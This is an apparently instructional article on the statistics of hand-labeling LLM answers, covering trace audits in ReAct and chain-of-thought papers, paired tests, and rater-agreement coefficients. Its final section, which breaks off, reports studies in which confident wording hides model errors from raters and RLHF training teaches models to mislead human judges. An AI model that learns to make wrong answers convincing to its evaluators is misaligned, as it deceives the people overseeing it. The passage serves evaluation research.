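The label "search result error" also complicates the comparison, because it can apply only to a method that searches. When ReAct lacked a fact and its search found nothing, raters could attribute the failure to the search. Chain of thought could not search, so it was likely to invent the missing fact. If search failures also count against ReAct, its rate of flawed runs rises to about 52%, almost the same as the 55% for chain of thought. Much of the difference the raters found was therefore in how the methods failed. That difference still matters to users, because they can notice an empty search more easily than an invented date.

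The last label in the table shows a fault in the scoring. For each method, more than a quarter of the sampled answers marked wrong were correct but did not exactly match the reference. For a question about a television series, for example, the model answered "Psych", but the reference was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If the sample is typical, the true accuracy was about 48% for ReAct and 49% for chain of thought, far above the published 27.4% and 29.4%. Yao and colleagues also found outdated references, including one for the size of a hotel that had since grown. Researchers can act on faults like these without a significance test.

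A reader can also check whether published percentages are possible. In a sample of 50 runs, each run is 2%, so every percentage must be an even whole number. All the chain-of-thought figures pass, but ReAct's 47%, 23% and 29% do not, and they add up to 99%. Counts of 24, 12 and 15 out of 51 would fit if someone had cut off the decimals instead of rounding. An extra run would not change the conclusions, but it would make the description of the sample slightly wrong.

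The raters' reliability is harder to judge. The researchers describe the labeling as manual but don't report how many raters there were, how well they agreed (by a measure such as kappa), or whether they knew which method they were rating. Hiding the method would have been difficult because a ReAct run contains searches and their results, but the researchers could at least have used outside raters with no stake in the new method.

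The labels also could not show why ReAct hallucinated less. Yao and colleagues credited its access to Wikipedia, which is plausible, but the two methods also differed in the format of their prompts and worked examples. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed such features one at a time. They used a simulated household game instead of HotpotQA, so their results do not affect the hallucination counts. When they replaced the helpful thoughts in the worked examples with stock phrases containing nothing about the task, the success rates of three GPT models changed little or improved. They concluded that the content of the traces had minimal influence, but Claude Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, which fits that conclusion poorly.

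### One sample, several counts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the plain chain-of-thought method that ReAct was compared with. The prompt includes a few worked examples with written reasoning, and the model then writes out its own. With this method, Google's LaMDA 137B solved 14.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen traces that had led to right answers.

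The paper gives more than one count of how many were flawed:

| Where and by what criterion | Flawed traces | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix text: right answer through incorrect reasoning | 1 | 2% | 0.4–10% |
| Main text: right answer by coincidence | 2 | 4% | 1–13% |
| Caption in the appendix: any notable imperfection | 7 | 14% | 7–26% |

The appendix text also lists five traces with minor imperfections. Adding the incorrect one makes six, which matches the six examples in the table under the caption.

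The examples show how easily a count can shift with the rater's judgment. One problem asks how many pieces guests took from five pies cut into eight pieces each, if 14 pieces were left over. In the trace, the guests ate 14 pieces and 26 were left. This reverses the two amounts, but the final answer of 26 is right. The researchers classed this as correct math with "inverted semantics". A stricter rater could reasonably say that the model misread the problem and was lucky.

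Other traces contain false equations, such as 60 − 1/3 = 40, where the model correctly removed a third of 60 workers but wrote the step badly. Five of the six printed examples fail the library's standard that every step must follow. The sixth only adds a true but irrelevant remark about someone's age.

The 95% intervals measure only the sampling variation from drawing these 50 traces and not others, assuming the labels are right. They don't include uncertainty about what counts as an error. Here, moving from the narrowest criterion to the broadest raises the rate from 2% to 14%, an increase larger than the gap ReAct's raters found among right answers. Reading another 500 traces would not help a reviewer who hadn't decided whether 60 − 1/3 = 40 counts as an error.

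Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces that had led to wrong answers and sorted them by what it would take to fix them. Four needed only their arithmetic corrected, eight had the wrong numbers in otherwise correct reasoning, and 11 were missing one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting.

If, as these counts suggest, 8% of LaMDA's failures needed only correct arithmetic, a calculator should have fixed that share of them. LaMDA failed on 85.7% of the problems, so its score should have risen by about 7 points. The Wilson interval for four in 50 runs from 3% to 19%, which gives a range of about 3 to 16 points. When the researchers attached a calculator, the score rose from 14.3% to 17.8% (17.3% in another passage). The gain was about half the best estimate and near the bottom of the range. Fifty traces were enough to show that a calculator would help, but too few to predict the size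 of the gain precisely.

The stated purpose of the reading was to understand why chain-of-thought prompting works, but the paper's experiments are much better evidence on that question than its labels. One explanation was that writing more text gives the model more computation, so the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots before answering. It scored 6.4%, about the same as the 6.5% it scored without any reasoning. When it wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. Reading the traces could not have shown this, because they all came from the same kind of prompt.

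### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that models would write out their reasoning without any worked examples if the prompt contained the phrase "Let's think step by step". Adding the phrase raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The researchers also tried other phrases, some deliberately useless.

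In one problem, the model had to work out how long 16 pieces of candy would last a girl who eats eight a day. After "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby", it wrote that the candy would last 2.2 days. After "Abrakadabra!", it wrote 2.75 days. When then prompted for the answer as a number, the model correctly gave 2 both times. The researchers marked both answers as right but noted that the reasoning was incorrect.

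They did not flag a third trace, in which the girl divides her candy into two days and has eight pieces left over. Nothing is left after two days. The eight pieces could be what she has at the end of the first day, but another rater might well have marked the remark as an error.

Reasoning can also be judged correct when the final answer is marked wrong. One multiple-choice question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be found. In its trace, the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it chose "house". The reference answer was "child's room". Kojima and colleagues labeled this reasoning correct. The phrase had lowered the model's accuracy on this benchmark from 68.8% to 64.6%, but they argued from such examples that it improved commonsense reasoning in ways the score did not reflect. They may be right, but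 in the main text they report only that "many" traces were logically correct. Without a count for the sample, a reader cannot tell whether these cases make up for the lower score.

How often a model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Wei and colleagues note of their own result that a model rarely reaches the exact number that solves a word problem by chance, but can easily guess a yes-or-no answer. As a rough illustration, LaMDA scored 65.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Suppose it either knew the answer or tossed a coin. It would then have known about 31% of the answers and guessed the other 69%, getting half of those right, so more than half of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. A reviewer who finds sound reasoning behind 49 of 50 correct math answers therefore can't assume the same for a multiple-choice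 test.

### The same questions for both models

The correct answers from ReAct and chain of thought came from separate random samples, and the two methods did not succeed on the same questions. If one method mostly solved easy questions, its traces might look cleaner for that reason alone. A paired design removes this problem by comparing both methods' answers to each question.

Suppose the library tests its old and new chatbot models on 100 questions each. Raters find hallucinations in 12 of the old model's answers and 6 of the new one's. If the models answered different questions, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.22.

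If both models answered the same questions, the library can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which exactly one model hallucinated. Suppose the old model also hallucinated on all six questions on which the new model did. That leaves six questions on which only the old model hallucinated and none on which only the new one did. If the models were equally good, each of these six would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all six falling the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

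Pairing helps only when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If the 12 questions one model failed included none of the six the other failed, the p-value would be 0.24, no better than with separate samples. If the models differ on fewer than six questions, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

To pair the ReAct comparison, Yao and colleagues would have had to draw questions at random and label both methods' runs on each, whether the answers were right or wrong. This would also have given the overall rates without weighting, but it would have left the number of right and wrong answers to chance. They instead chose 50 of each.

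Wei and colleagues carried out half of a paired comparison. They read 45 errors by PaLM 62B and classed 20 as misunderstandings of the problem, 18 as missing a step and seven as something else. They then checked which of these problems the larger PaLM 540B solved, and found that it had fixed a substantial share of the errors in every category. But a sample made up entirely of the smaller model's errors can only show improvements, not problems that the smaller model solved and the larger one failed. Even an equally good model would probably have solved some of the 45. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.9% to 56.9%, so the larger model clearly fixed far more errors than it introduced. The hand-read errors add some detail about which kinds of mistakes disappeared.

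### Many categories, few answers

The more labels a reviewer compares, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't there. If two models are identical and a reviewer tests one label at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. With 10 independent labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 20 it is about 64%. Labels on the same answers are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide.

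The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. ReAct's raters used four labels for flaws or failures that could apply to both methods, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0125. The p-value for the difference in hallucination among wrong answers is well below that. So is the p-value for the difference in reasoning errors, at about 0.001 if the count for ReAct was 24 out of 51. Reasoning errors were more common with ReAct, which the paper acknowledges and attributes to the method's rigid alternation of reasoning and searching.

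Correcting for ten tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, so detecting a difference between 6% and 14% takes about 368 answers per group instead of 217. Choosing one main comparison before reading any answers, and treating the other labels as exploratory, avoids this increase.

The number of comparisons can grow quickly, as it did in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered well-known logic puzzles so that the familiar answer no longer fitted. They then read 50 traces by hand, ten from each of five open models, partly to compare the models' weaknesses. They gave every sentence in each trace one of five labels, such as a sound step, a faulty deduction or a correct conclusion from a false premise. They also sorted the sources of errors into eight categories.

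A study of ten traces from each of five models is useful for finding types of error, but it is weak evidence for ranking the models. Comparing each pair of models on five labels gives 50 comparisons, before counting the eight finer categories. Even if the models were all the same, two or three of the 50 would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold. The sample for each model is also small. If five of a model's ten traces contain a certain error, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. Counting sentences instead of traces makes the sample look larger, but sentences in the same trace are not independent. For example, the codebook has a category for errors that carry over from one step to the next.

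Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, read the same number of runs but claimed less. They tested GPT-5 on two jobs that require following a long rulebook: assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records and calculating offense levels under US federal sentencing guidelines. With a ReAct-style agent, the model got 1% of the hospital cases and 15.5% of the sentencing cases exactly right. They then read 50 failed runs, 25 from each job, and labeled each by where it first visibly went wrong.

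In 38 of the 50 answers, the agent departed from the overall procedure, usually by choosing the wrong branch of the manual early and continuing sensibly from there. In seven it stopped too soon, and in five it missed a required element. Soni and colleagues present these labels as a description of recurring patterns, not a precise estimate of how common they are.

The caution is justified. The Wilson interval for 38 in 50 is 63% to 86%, but it has no clear meaning unless the runs were a random sample, and the account of the analysis doesn't describe them as one. The equal split between the jobs also gives sentencing half the weight, although sentencing produced only about 15% of the failures. The account also omits the number of raters and how well they agreed.

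Five of the 25 sentencing runs had a missing element, compared with none of the 25 hospital coding runs. The researchers suggest that hospital runs more often go wrong earlier, before such an omission could matter. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.050 for the difference, which misses the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for the three labels compared. The pattern is still reasonable to test on new runs.

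## How to measure whether raters agree

A 95% interval doesn't account for how much the labels depend on who assigned them. To measure this, reviewers have two or more people label the same answers separately and compare the results.

Suppose two of the library's raters, A and B, both check the same 100 chatbot answers for hallucinations:

| | B: hallucination | B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
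| A: hallucination | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A: none | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of answers to which both raters gave the same label. Here it is (1 + 90)/100, or 91%. This figure is misleading because two people who pass almost every answer will agree on almost every answer, whether or not they can recognize a hallucination. The overall rates are just as misleading. A found hallucinations in 5% of the answers and B in 6%, but they flagged only one answer in common.

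### Cohen's kappa

Cohen proposed a correction in 1960 that is still the most common one. It compares observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that the same raters would reach if their labels had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if B's 100 labels were shuffled and reassigned at random. On average, both raters would then mark a hallucination on 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of answers and no hallucination on 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6% by chance. The raters actually agreed on 91%, which is 1.4 points above chance out of a possible 10.4, so kappa is 0.014/0.104, or about 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than shuffled labels would give, and a negative value means less than that.

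Kappa is much higher when the labels are balanced. If both raters had marked a hallucination on 46 answers, only A on four, only B on five and neither on 45, observed agreement would still be 91%. Shuffled labels would now agree only half the time, and kappa would be 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

Kappa is itself an estimate from a sample, so it needs an interval. A quick approximation of its standard error is

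√(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/n) / (1 − Pₑ)

For the balanced table, the standard error is 0.057, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.93. For the original table, it is 0.275, which gives an interval of −0.40 to 0.67. The shortcut treats Pₑ as a fixed number, which makes the interval too wide when one label is rare. A fuller formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives −0.18 to 0.45 for the original table.

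Even the narrower interval runs from no agreement to moderate agreement, because the estimate depends heavily on one shared hallucination. Kappa would have been −0.05 if B had missed it, and 0.29 if B had also caught one of the four that only A flagged. Both raters flagged only one of the ten answers that at least one of them flagged, and the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 2% to 40%. A sample of 100 answers can therefore contain very little information about agreement on hallucinations.

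### More raters, ordered scores and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more raters. For each answer, it takes the share of all possible pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters mark a hallucination, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that answer counts as 1/3. Pₒ is the average over all answers, and

Pₑ = the sum of pₖ² over all categories

where pₖ is the share of all labels, from all raters together, that fall in category k. Despite its name, the measure generalizes an older coefficient, Scott's pi, as Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, points out. Scott's pi pools the raters' labels before calculating chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's habits separate. On the library's table the two differ only in the third decimal place.

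With several raters, "observed agreement" can mean either the share of items on which all raters agree or the average agreement across pairs of raters. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports 84% observed agreement among three people who classified 57 clinical trials by whether each trial randomized individuals or whole communities. This must be the share of trials on which all three agreed, because the paper's other figures give a pairwise average of about 89%.

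Weighted kappa is for two raters whose labels have an order, such as no error, minor error and serious error. Ordinary kappa treats a dispute between "minor" and "serious" as no better than one between "none" and "serious". The weighted version gives each disagreement a cost and compares the average observed cost with the average cost under shuffling:

weighted κ = 1 − observed cost / expected cost

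Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of steps between the two labels, and quadratic weights by the square of that number. Suppose A and B grade 100 answers for severity. They give the same grade to 90 answers, differ by one step on eight and differ by two steps on two. If each rater gives the three grades, in order, to 84, 10 and 6 answers, ordinary kappa is 0.64, linear kappa is 0.69 and quadratic kappa is 0.73. A published weighted kappa therefore means little unless the researchers state the weights.

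Krippendorff's alpha covers the most situations. It allows any number of raters, labels with or without an order, and gaps where a rater skipped an answer. It is calculated from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For two unordered labels, Dₒ is the share of label pairs that conflict, and Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn from the whole pool would conflict. The library's raters produced 200 labels, 11 of which were "hallucination", so Dₑ is 2 × 11 × 189 / (200 × 199), or 0.1045. Dₒ is 0.09, so alpha is about 0.14. Alpha would be the natural choice if five raters had each read only part of the sample.

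### The dispute over rare labels

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990, and Shankar and Bangdiwala restate and test them in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). In the first, agreement is high but kappa is low because nearly all the labels are the same, as in the library's table. In the second, kappa can be higher when raters flag answers at different rates than when they flag at the same rate. Suppose A and B agree on flagging ten answers and passing 70, and disagree on 20. If each rater alone flagged ten of the disputed answers, kappa is 0.38. If A alone flagged all 20, kappa rises to 0.41, although A now flags three times as many answers as B.

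Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. For hallucinations, it is

2 × both / (2 × both + only A + only B)

which is 2/11, or about 0.18, in the library's table. For "no hallucination" it is 180/189, or 0.95. The two figures show where the raters agree and where they don't, which no single coefficient can do.

Gwet's remedy was a new coefficient, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different idea of chance. In Gwet's model, a rater who knows the right label gives it, and a rater who doesn't know tosses a coin. Lucky agreement can occur only when at least one of the raters is guessing, and then it occurs half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the spread of the labels, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters flagged. This equals 1 when half the labels are positive,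 as they would be if everyone were tossing coins, and approaches 0 when nearly all labels are the same. Half of it is the chance agreement:

Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

In the library's table, p is 0.055, so by this estimate guessing affected about 21% of the answers and produced agreement on 10.4%. AC1 is (0.91 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.104), or about 0.90. With more than two labels, Pₑ is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all labels, divided by one less than the number of labels.

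| Measure | When it applies | Rare hallucinations | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | Any labels | 91% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more raters, the same number for each answer | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, gaps allowed, ordered or unordered labels | 0.14 | 0.82 |
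| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered labels | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on hallucinations | Two raters, one label of special interest | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Gwet's main argument against kappa is that it can change even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each label 90% of answers correctly, whether or not the answer contains a hallucination, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of answers however common hallucinations are. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 if half the answers contain a hallucination, but only 0.25 if 5% do.

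Kappa does behave this way, but that isn't obviously a fault. At a hallucination rate of 5%, each of these raters correctly flags 4.5% of all answers and wrongly flags 9.5%, so about two thirds of their flags are false alarms. Their skill is the same as before, but their hallucination labels are much less trustworthy, and the fall in kappa reflects that. AC1 instead rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains why. If two raters independently flag the same share p of answers, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as a label becomes rarer. In one of the paper's examples, both raters give a positive label to 90% of cases and disagree as much as those totals allow. They still agree on 80% of cases, which gives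 a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

AC1 also barely distinguishes real labels from shuffled ones in the library's table. The real labels give an AC1 of 0.90, while shuffling rater B's labels would give an expected agreement of 89.6% and an AC1 of 0.88. Shankar and Bangdiwala's preferred measure, called B, has the same problem. It divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the raters' totals, which gives 0.90 for the real labels and about 0.89 for shuffled ones.

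Gwet also showed mathematically that AC1 is less biased than competing coefficients. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" agreement in that proof comes from the same coin-tossing model as AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closest to it. They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate use, with its own scale of interpretation.

The coin-tossing model is also a doubtful account of how raters behave, because an unsure rater may simply choose the usual label. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 in general, but in one of their own results a high AC1 would hide the raters' lack of expertise. When their three raters classified the designs of the 57 trials, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The researchers explain that the raters didn't know enough to tell the less common designs from the "parallel" design, which most trials had.

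### The same dispute in recent AI studies

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a Google model to summarize Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers checked 100 summaries for factuality, meaning that the harm in the summary also appeared in the post. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. Rowe and colleagues call kappa "heavily deflated" and take observed agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability.

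Only one table fits the published figures: both researchers rejected two summaries, one alone rejected three, the other alone rejected five, and both accepted 90. After discussion, they judged 93% factual, which leaves seven rejections, so they must have upheld five of the eight disputed ones. One researcher or the other had therefore initially accepted five of the seven faulty summaries. The low kappa was a useful warning of this problem, which the high AC1 obscured.

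*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), by Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, reports an even larger gap. Two experts in tax law scored a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. Their scores for form were identical on 78.6% of the summaries and never differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa was −0.11, while AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores, was 0.98. Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2 and describe kappa as uninformative when nearly all scores are the same.

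We can reconstruct the scores from the experts' averages. One expert gave four of the 28 summaries a 4, the other gave two a 4, and all the other scores were 5s. They never marked down the same summary. AC2 is still nearly perfect because, with quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts as 94% agreement. Shuffling one expert's scores among the summaries would still have given an AC2 of 0.98 or 0.99. The experts agreed that the form was good, which is what the researchers most wanted to know, but the scores don't show that they could agree on which summaries were slightly worse.

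Low coefficients can mislead too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges gave an answer the same verdict after it was translated. One judge's refusal labels matched 99.89% of the time across six languages, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. They correctly conclude that high raw agreement in such cases reflects how common a label is, not how reliable the judge is. But with 300 answers in six languages, a single odd label among the 1,800 would produce both figures. The test contained practically no refusals, so it could not show whether the judge recognizes them consistently.

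Kappa is also zero whenever one rater gives every answer the same label, unless the other rater gives every answer that label too, in which case kappa is undefined. Kappa was zero for this reason on three of the features that Rowe and colleagues checked, with samples of only 8 to 14 posts.

The library wants to know whether its raters recognize the same hallucinations, so the relevant figures are kappa and the 0.18. AC1 adds little to the observed agreement of 91% and would be misleading on its own. If kappa is low because the sample contains almost no hallucinations, the remedy is to label more of them.

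### What to report

Readers can calculate any of these coefficients, including AC1 and kappa, from the table of counts, but they can't recover the table from a single coefficient. Publishing the four numbers 1, 4, 5 and 90 takes less space than defending a choice of coefficient, and it also shows whether the disagreement is one-sided. If A had flagged 20 answers that B passed and B had flagged none that A passed, the raters would probably be applying different thresholds, which a clearer rule might fix. For three or more raters, researchers can publish the individual labels.

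Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the answers for double labeling. The library could include more hallucinations by having both raters read its earlier sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers, 21% of which contained one. This gives better information about agreement on hallucinations, but it also raises kappa. For two independent raters who are each 90% accurate, kappa would be about 0.54 in that sample and 0.21 in the full list, where about 3.9% of answers contain a hallucination. The library should either say that its kappa applies to the sample or reweight the cells of the table to match the full list. Rowe and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.783 for identifying posts about AI harm, but the model had classed half the posts in that sample as harmful, compared with only about a tenth of the whole collection.

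Many papers compare kappa with fixed cut-offs, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Zec and colleagues use a simpler version in which values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate discordance. Raters in an audit of legal research tools reached a kappa of 0.77, which is "substantial" on the first scale and high on the second.

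The scale doesn't account for how common each label is or what the labels will be used for. The two raters who are 90% accurate have "substantial" agreement when half the answers contain hallucinations, but only "fair" agreement when 5% do. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to decide which fault to fix first, but far too low to decide which of two similar models is safer. AC1 tends to give much higher values than kappa, and the library's 0.90 would count as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object most strongly to applying the scale to AC1, and describe this as "whitewashing" the faults of a rating method.

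### A kappa below zero and a correlation of 0.79

*LuxIT* is a collection of 227,507 questions and instructions with answers, written in Luxembourgish by a language model from news and encyclopedia articles. To check its quality, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers independently score 100 randomly chosen items from 1 to 3 on four criteria. Fleiss' kappa was 0.243 for language quality and −0.019 for factual accuracy. Valline and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and report that 94.2% of the retained items were "Excellent" for factual accuracy. They take this as a sign of generally high quality but acknowledge that the individual judgments were subjective.

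The majority vote doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If three raters each gave the top score to a random 85% of items, without reading any of them, 94% of items would still have a majority for the top score. The reported percentage also appears to cover only the 69 items that passed all four criteria, including factual accuracy, which would make it 65 out of 69 and leave out the 31 items that failed.

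The low kappa doesn't prove that the items were inaccurate either. Most accuracy scores were at the top of the scale, where kappa becomes unstable. The instructions may have lowered agreement further, because raters had to use only the item's text, not the original article. A rater who knew the subject could spot an error that the others couldn't check. Valline and colleagues suggest more detailed scoring rules and practice sessions. Letting raters see the article would probably help at least as much.

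Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, had three experts rate conversations between a data-analysis assistant and a simulated user on a five-point scale for their benchmark, ConDABench. In a first round of 50 conversations, half of them shared, their agreement was 56.78. They then discussed the cases they had rated differently and rated a second batch of similar size. Agreement rose to 79.24, above the level the researchers had set as acceptable.

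These figures are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, not percentages of agreement. Correlation measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. If one expert always scored a point lower than another, the correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score. Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha would count the gap as disagreement.

The rise is encouraging but uncertain. If each round had 25 shared conversations, the 95% intervals for the correlations are about 0.22 to 0.79 and 0.58 to 0.90, and a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.15. The discussion may well have helped, since talking through disputed cases can show the experts where they read the scale differently. It may also have taught them to follow whoever argued most confidently, and either effect could raise the correlation between their scores.

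### From separate labels to a final one

Agreement is worth measuring only if raters first work independently. Once they have discussed an answer, they will usually agree about it, so the coefficient reflects their discussion more than their independent judgments. hamel.dev describes a suitable process, in which raters label the same examples separately, calculate their agreement and collect the conflicts. They then meet to identify which part of the codebook caused each conflict, write a definition, rule or example to settle it, and relabel the affected answers. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

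Settling a final label in this way is called adjudication. A majority vote is quick but discards the argument of an outvoted rater, who may be the only one who noticed an invented date. Discussion lets that rater point to the evidence, but it takes longer, and junior raters may give way to senior ones. Whichever method they use, researchers should publish the agreement figure from before adjudication, as Rowe and colleagues do, because the final labels contain no disagreement.

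Adjudication can change the result a great deal when failures are rare. A and B flagged ten different answers between them but agreed on only one, so the library's final rate could be anything from 1% to 10%, depending on how they settle the other nine. They never discuss the 90 answers that neither flagged, although both may have missed hallucinations there. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. The same calculation here gives 5 × 6 / 1 = 30 hallucinations. This estimate assumes that every flag is correct and that the raters' misses are independent, and an overlap of one makes it too unstable to publish. But it shows that low agreement can mean missed hallucinations as well as false alarms, so someone should reread a sample of the 90.

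Raters can resolve some disagreements by correcting slips or clarifying an ambiguous codebook, but others remain. Piccioli and colleagues' two experts first read and discussed ten judgments together, then labeled ten more separately, compared results and finished the guidelines. They then independently labeled 20 new judgments. One found 47 legal issues, and the other found 37 of the same issues and no others. Kappa is unsuitable here because nobody can count the issues that both experts left out. The researchers instead use F1, which here is the same calculation as agreement on hallucinations and gives 2 × 37 / (47 + 37), or 88%. They consider the remaining gap inherent to the task, since lawyers can reasonably divide a judgment into issues in more than one way.

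That is a plausible reading, given how one-sided the difference was and how much the experts had prepared. It would be a weak explanation after one round with a vague codebook. A practical test is whether each rater understands the other's reason and still disagrees. If so, the question may be contested, and readers should be told about the disagreement instead of being given a single label. The library could then report that both raters found a hallucination in 1% of answers and at least one rater did in 10%.

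### One expert or several

hamel.dev advises most small and medium-sized companies not to use several raters at all. A single domain expert, whom the guide calls a "benevolent dictator", should decide what counts as good: a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, for example, or a lawyer for a tool that analyzes legal documents. One person avoids conflicting labels and endless meetings, and can still ask others for advice. A team that seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction may have given its product too broad a purpose. The guide is also wary of outside raters, who may follow the written rules but lack the expert's unwritten knowledge of users.

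This is good advice for a team deciding what to fix next, because a consistent standard matters more than a precise rate, and the team will notice mistakes when a fix doesn't help. The guide makes an exception for large organizations that work in several fields or cultures, where one person may not understand all the users. For these organizations, it recommends measuring agreement with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa.

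The case for using several raters is stronger when the result will be published as a number. In the same 20 judgments, Piccioli and colleagues' model found about 60% of the legal issues that one expert listed and 76% of those that the other listed. Both experts had doctorates in tax law and had written the guidelines together. With only one of them, the study would have reported only one of these figures, and readers could not have known that using the other expert would change it by about 16 points. Asking a lone expert to relabel some answers a few weeks later would reveal carelessness or changing standards, but not a personal view that the expert holds consistently.

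The second rater doesn't need to read everything, which limits the extra work. In Piccioli and colleagues' study, both experts labeled 20 of the 50 judgments and divided the other 30 between them, which took 70 readings instead of 100. The library could have one librarian decide all the final labels and a colleague independently label a random 40% of the answers. If hallucinations are rare, the colleague should also read a random selection of the answers the librarian flagged, mixed with some unflagged ones to avoid revealing the librarian's labels. Agreement between the two would show that another person can apply the codebook the same way, though both could still be wrong.

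## Experiments on how accurately people judge answers

Two raters can agree because they made the same mistake, so researchers measure accuracy by giving raters answers that the researchers already know are right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that the rater passes. A rater who passes every answer has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

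### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Five language models wrote how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound cautious or authoritative. Raters recruited online marked the answers that contained a factual error, and could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully labeled a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates.

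| Tone | Factual errors according to online raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The online raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers thought they were the least accurate. If the smaller set is typical, the online raters caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones, assuming all their flags were correct.

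The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. That difference could be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.14). But the Wilson interval for the assertive answers' error rate starts at 15%, far above the online raters' 2.2%.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues planted answers to a different request, and raters scored them below the genuine answer beside them more than 97% of the time. The raters also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64.

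### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually with a program that imitates human judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In the first, the models answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer. In the second, they wrote a program. The 35 raters for the first task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. None knew which version of the model they were judging.

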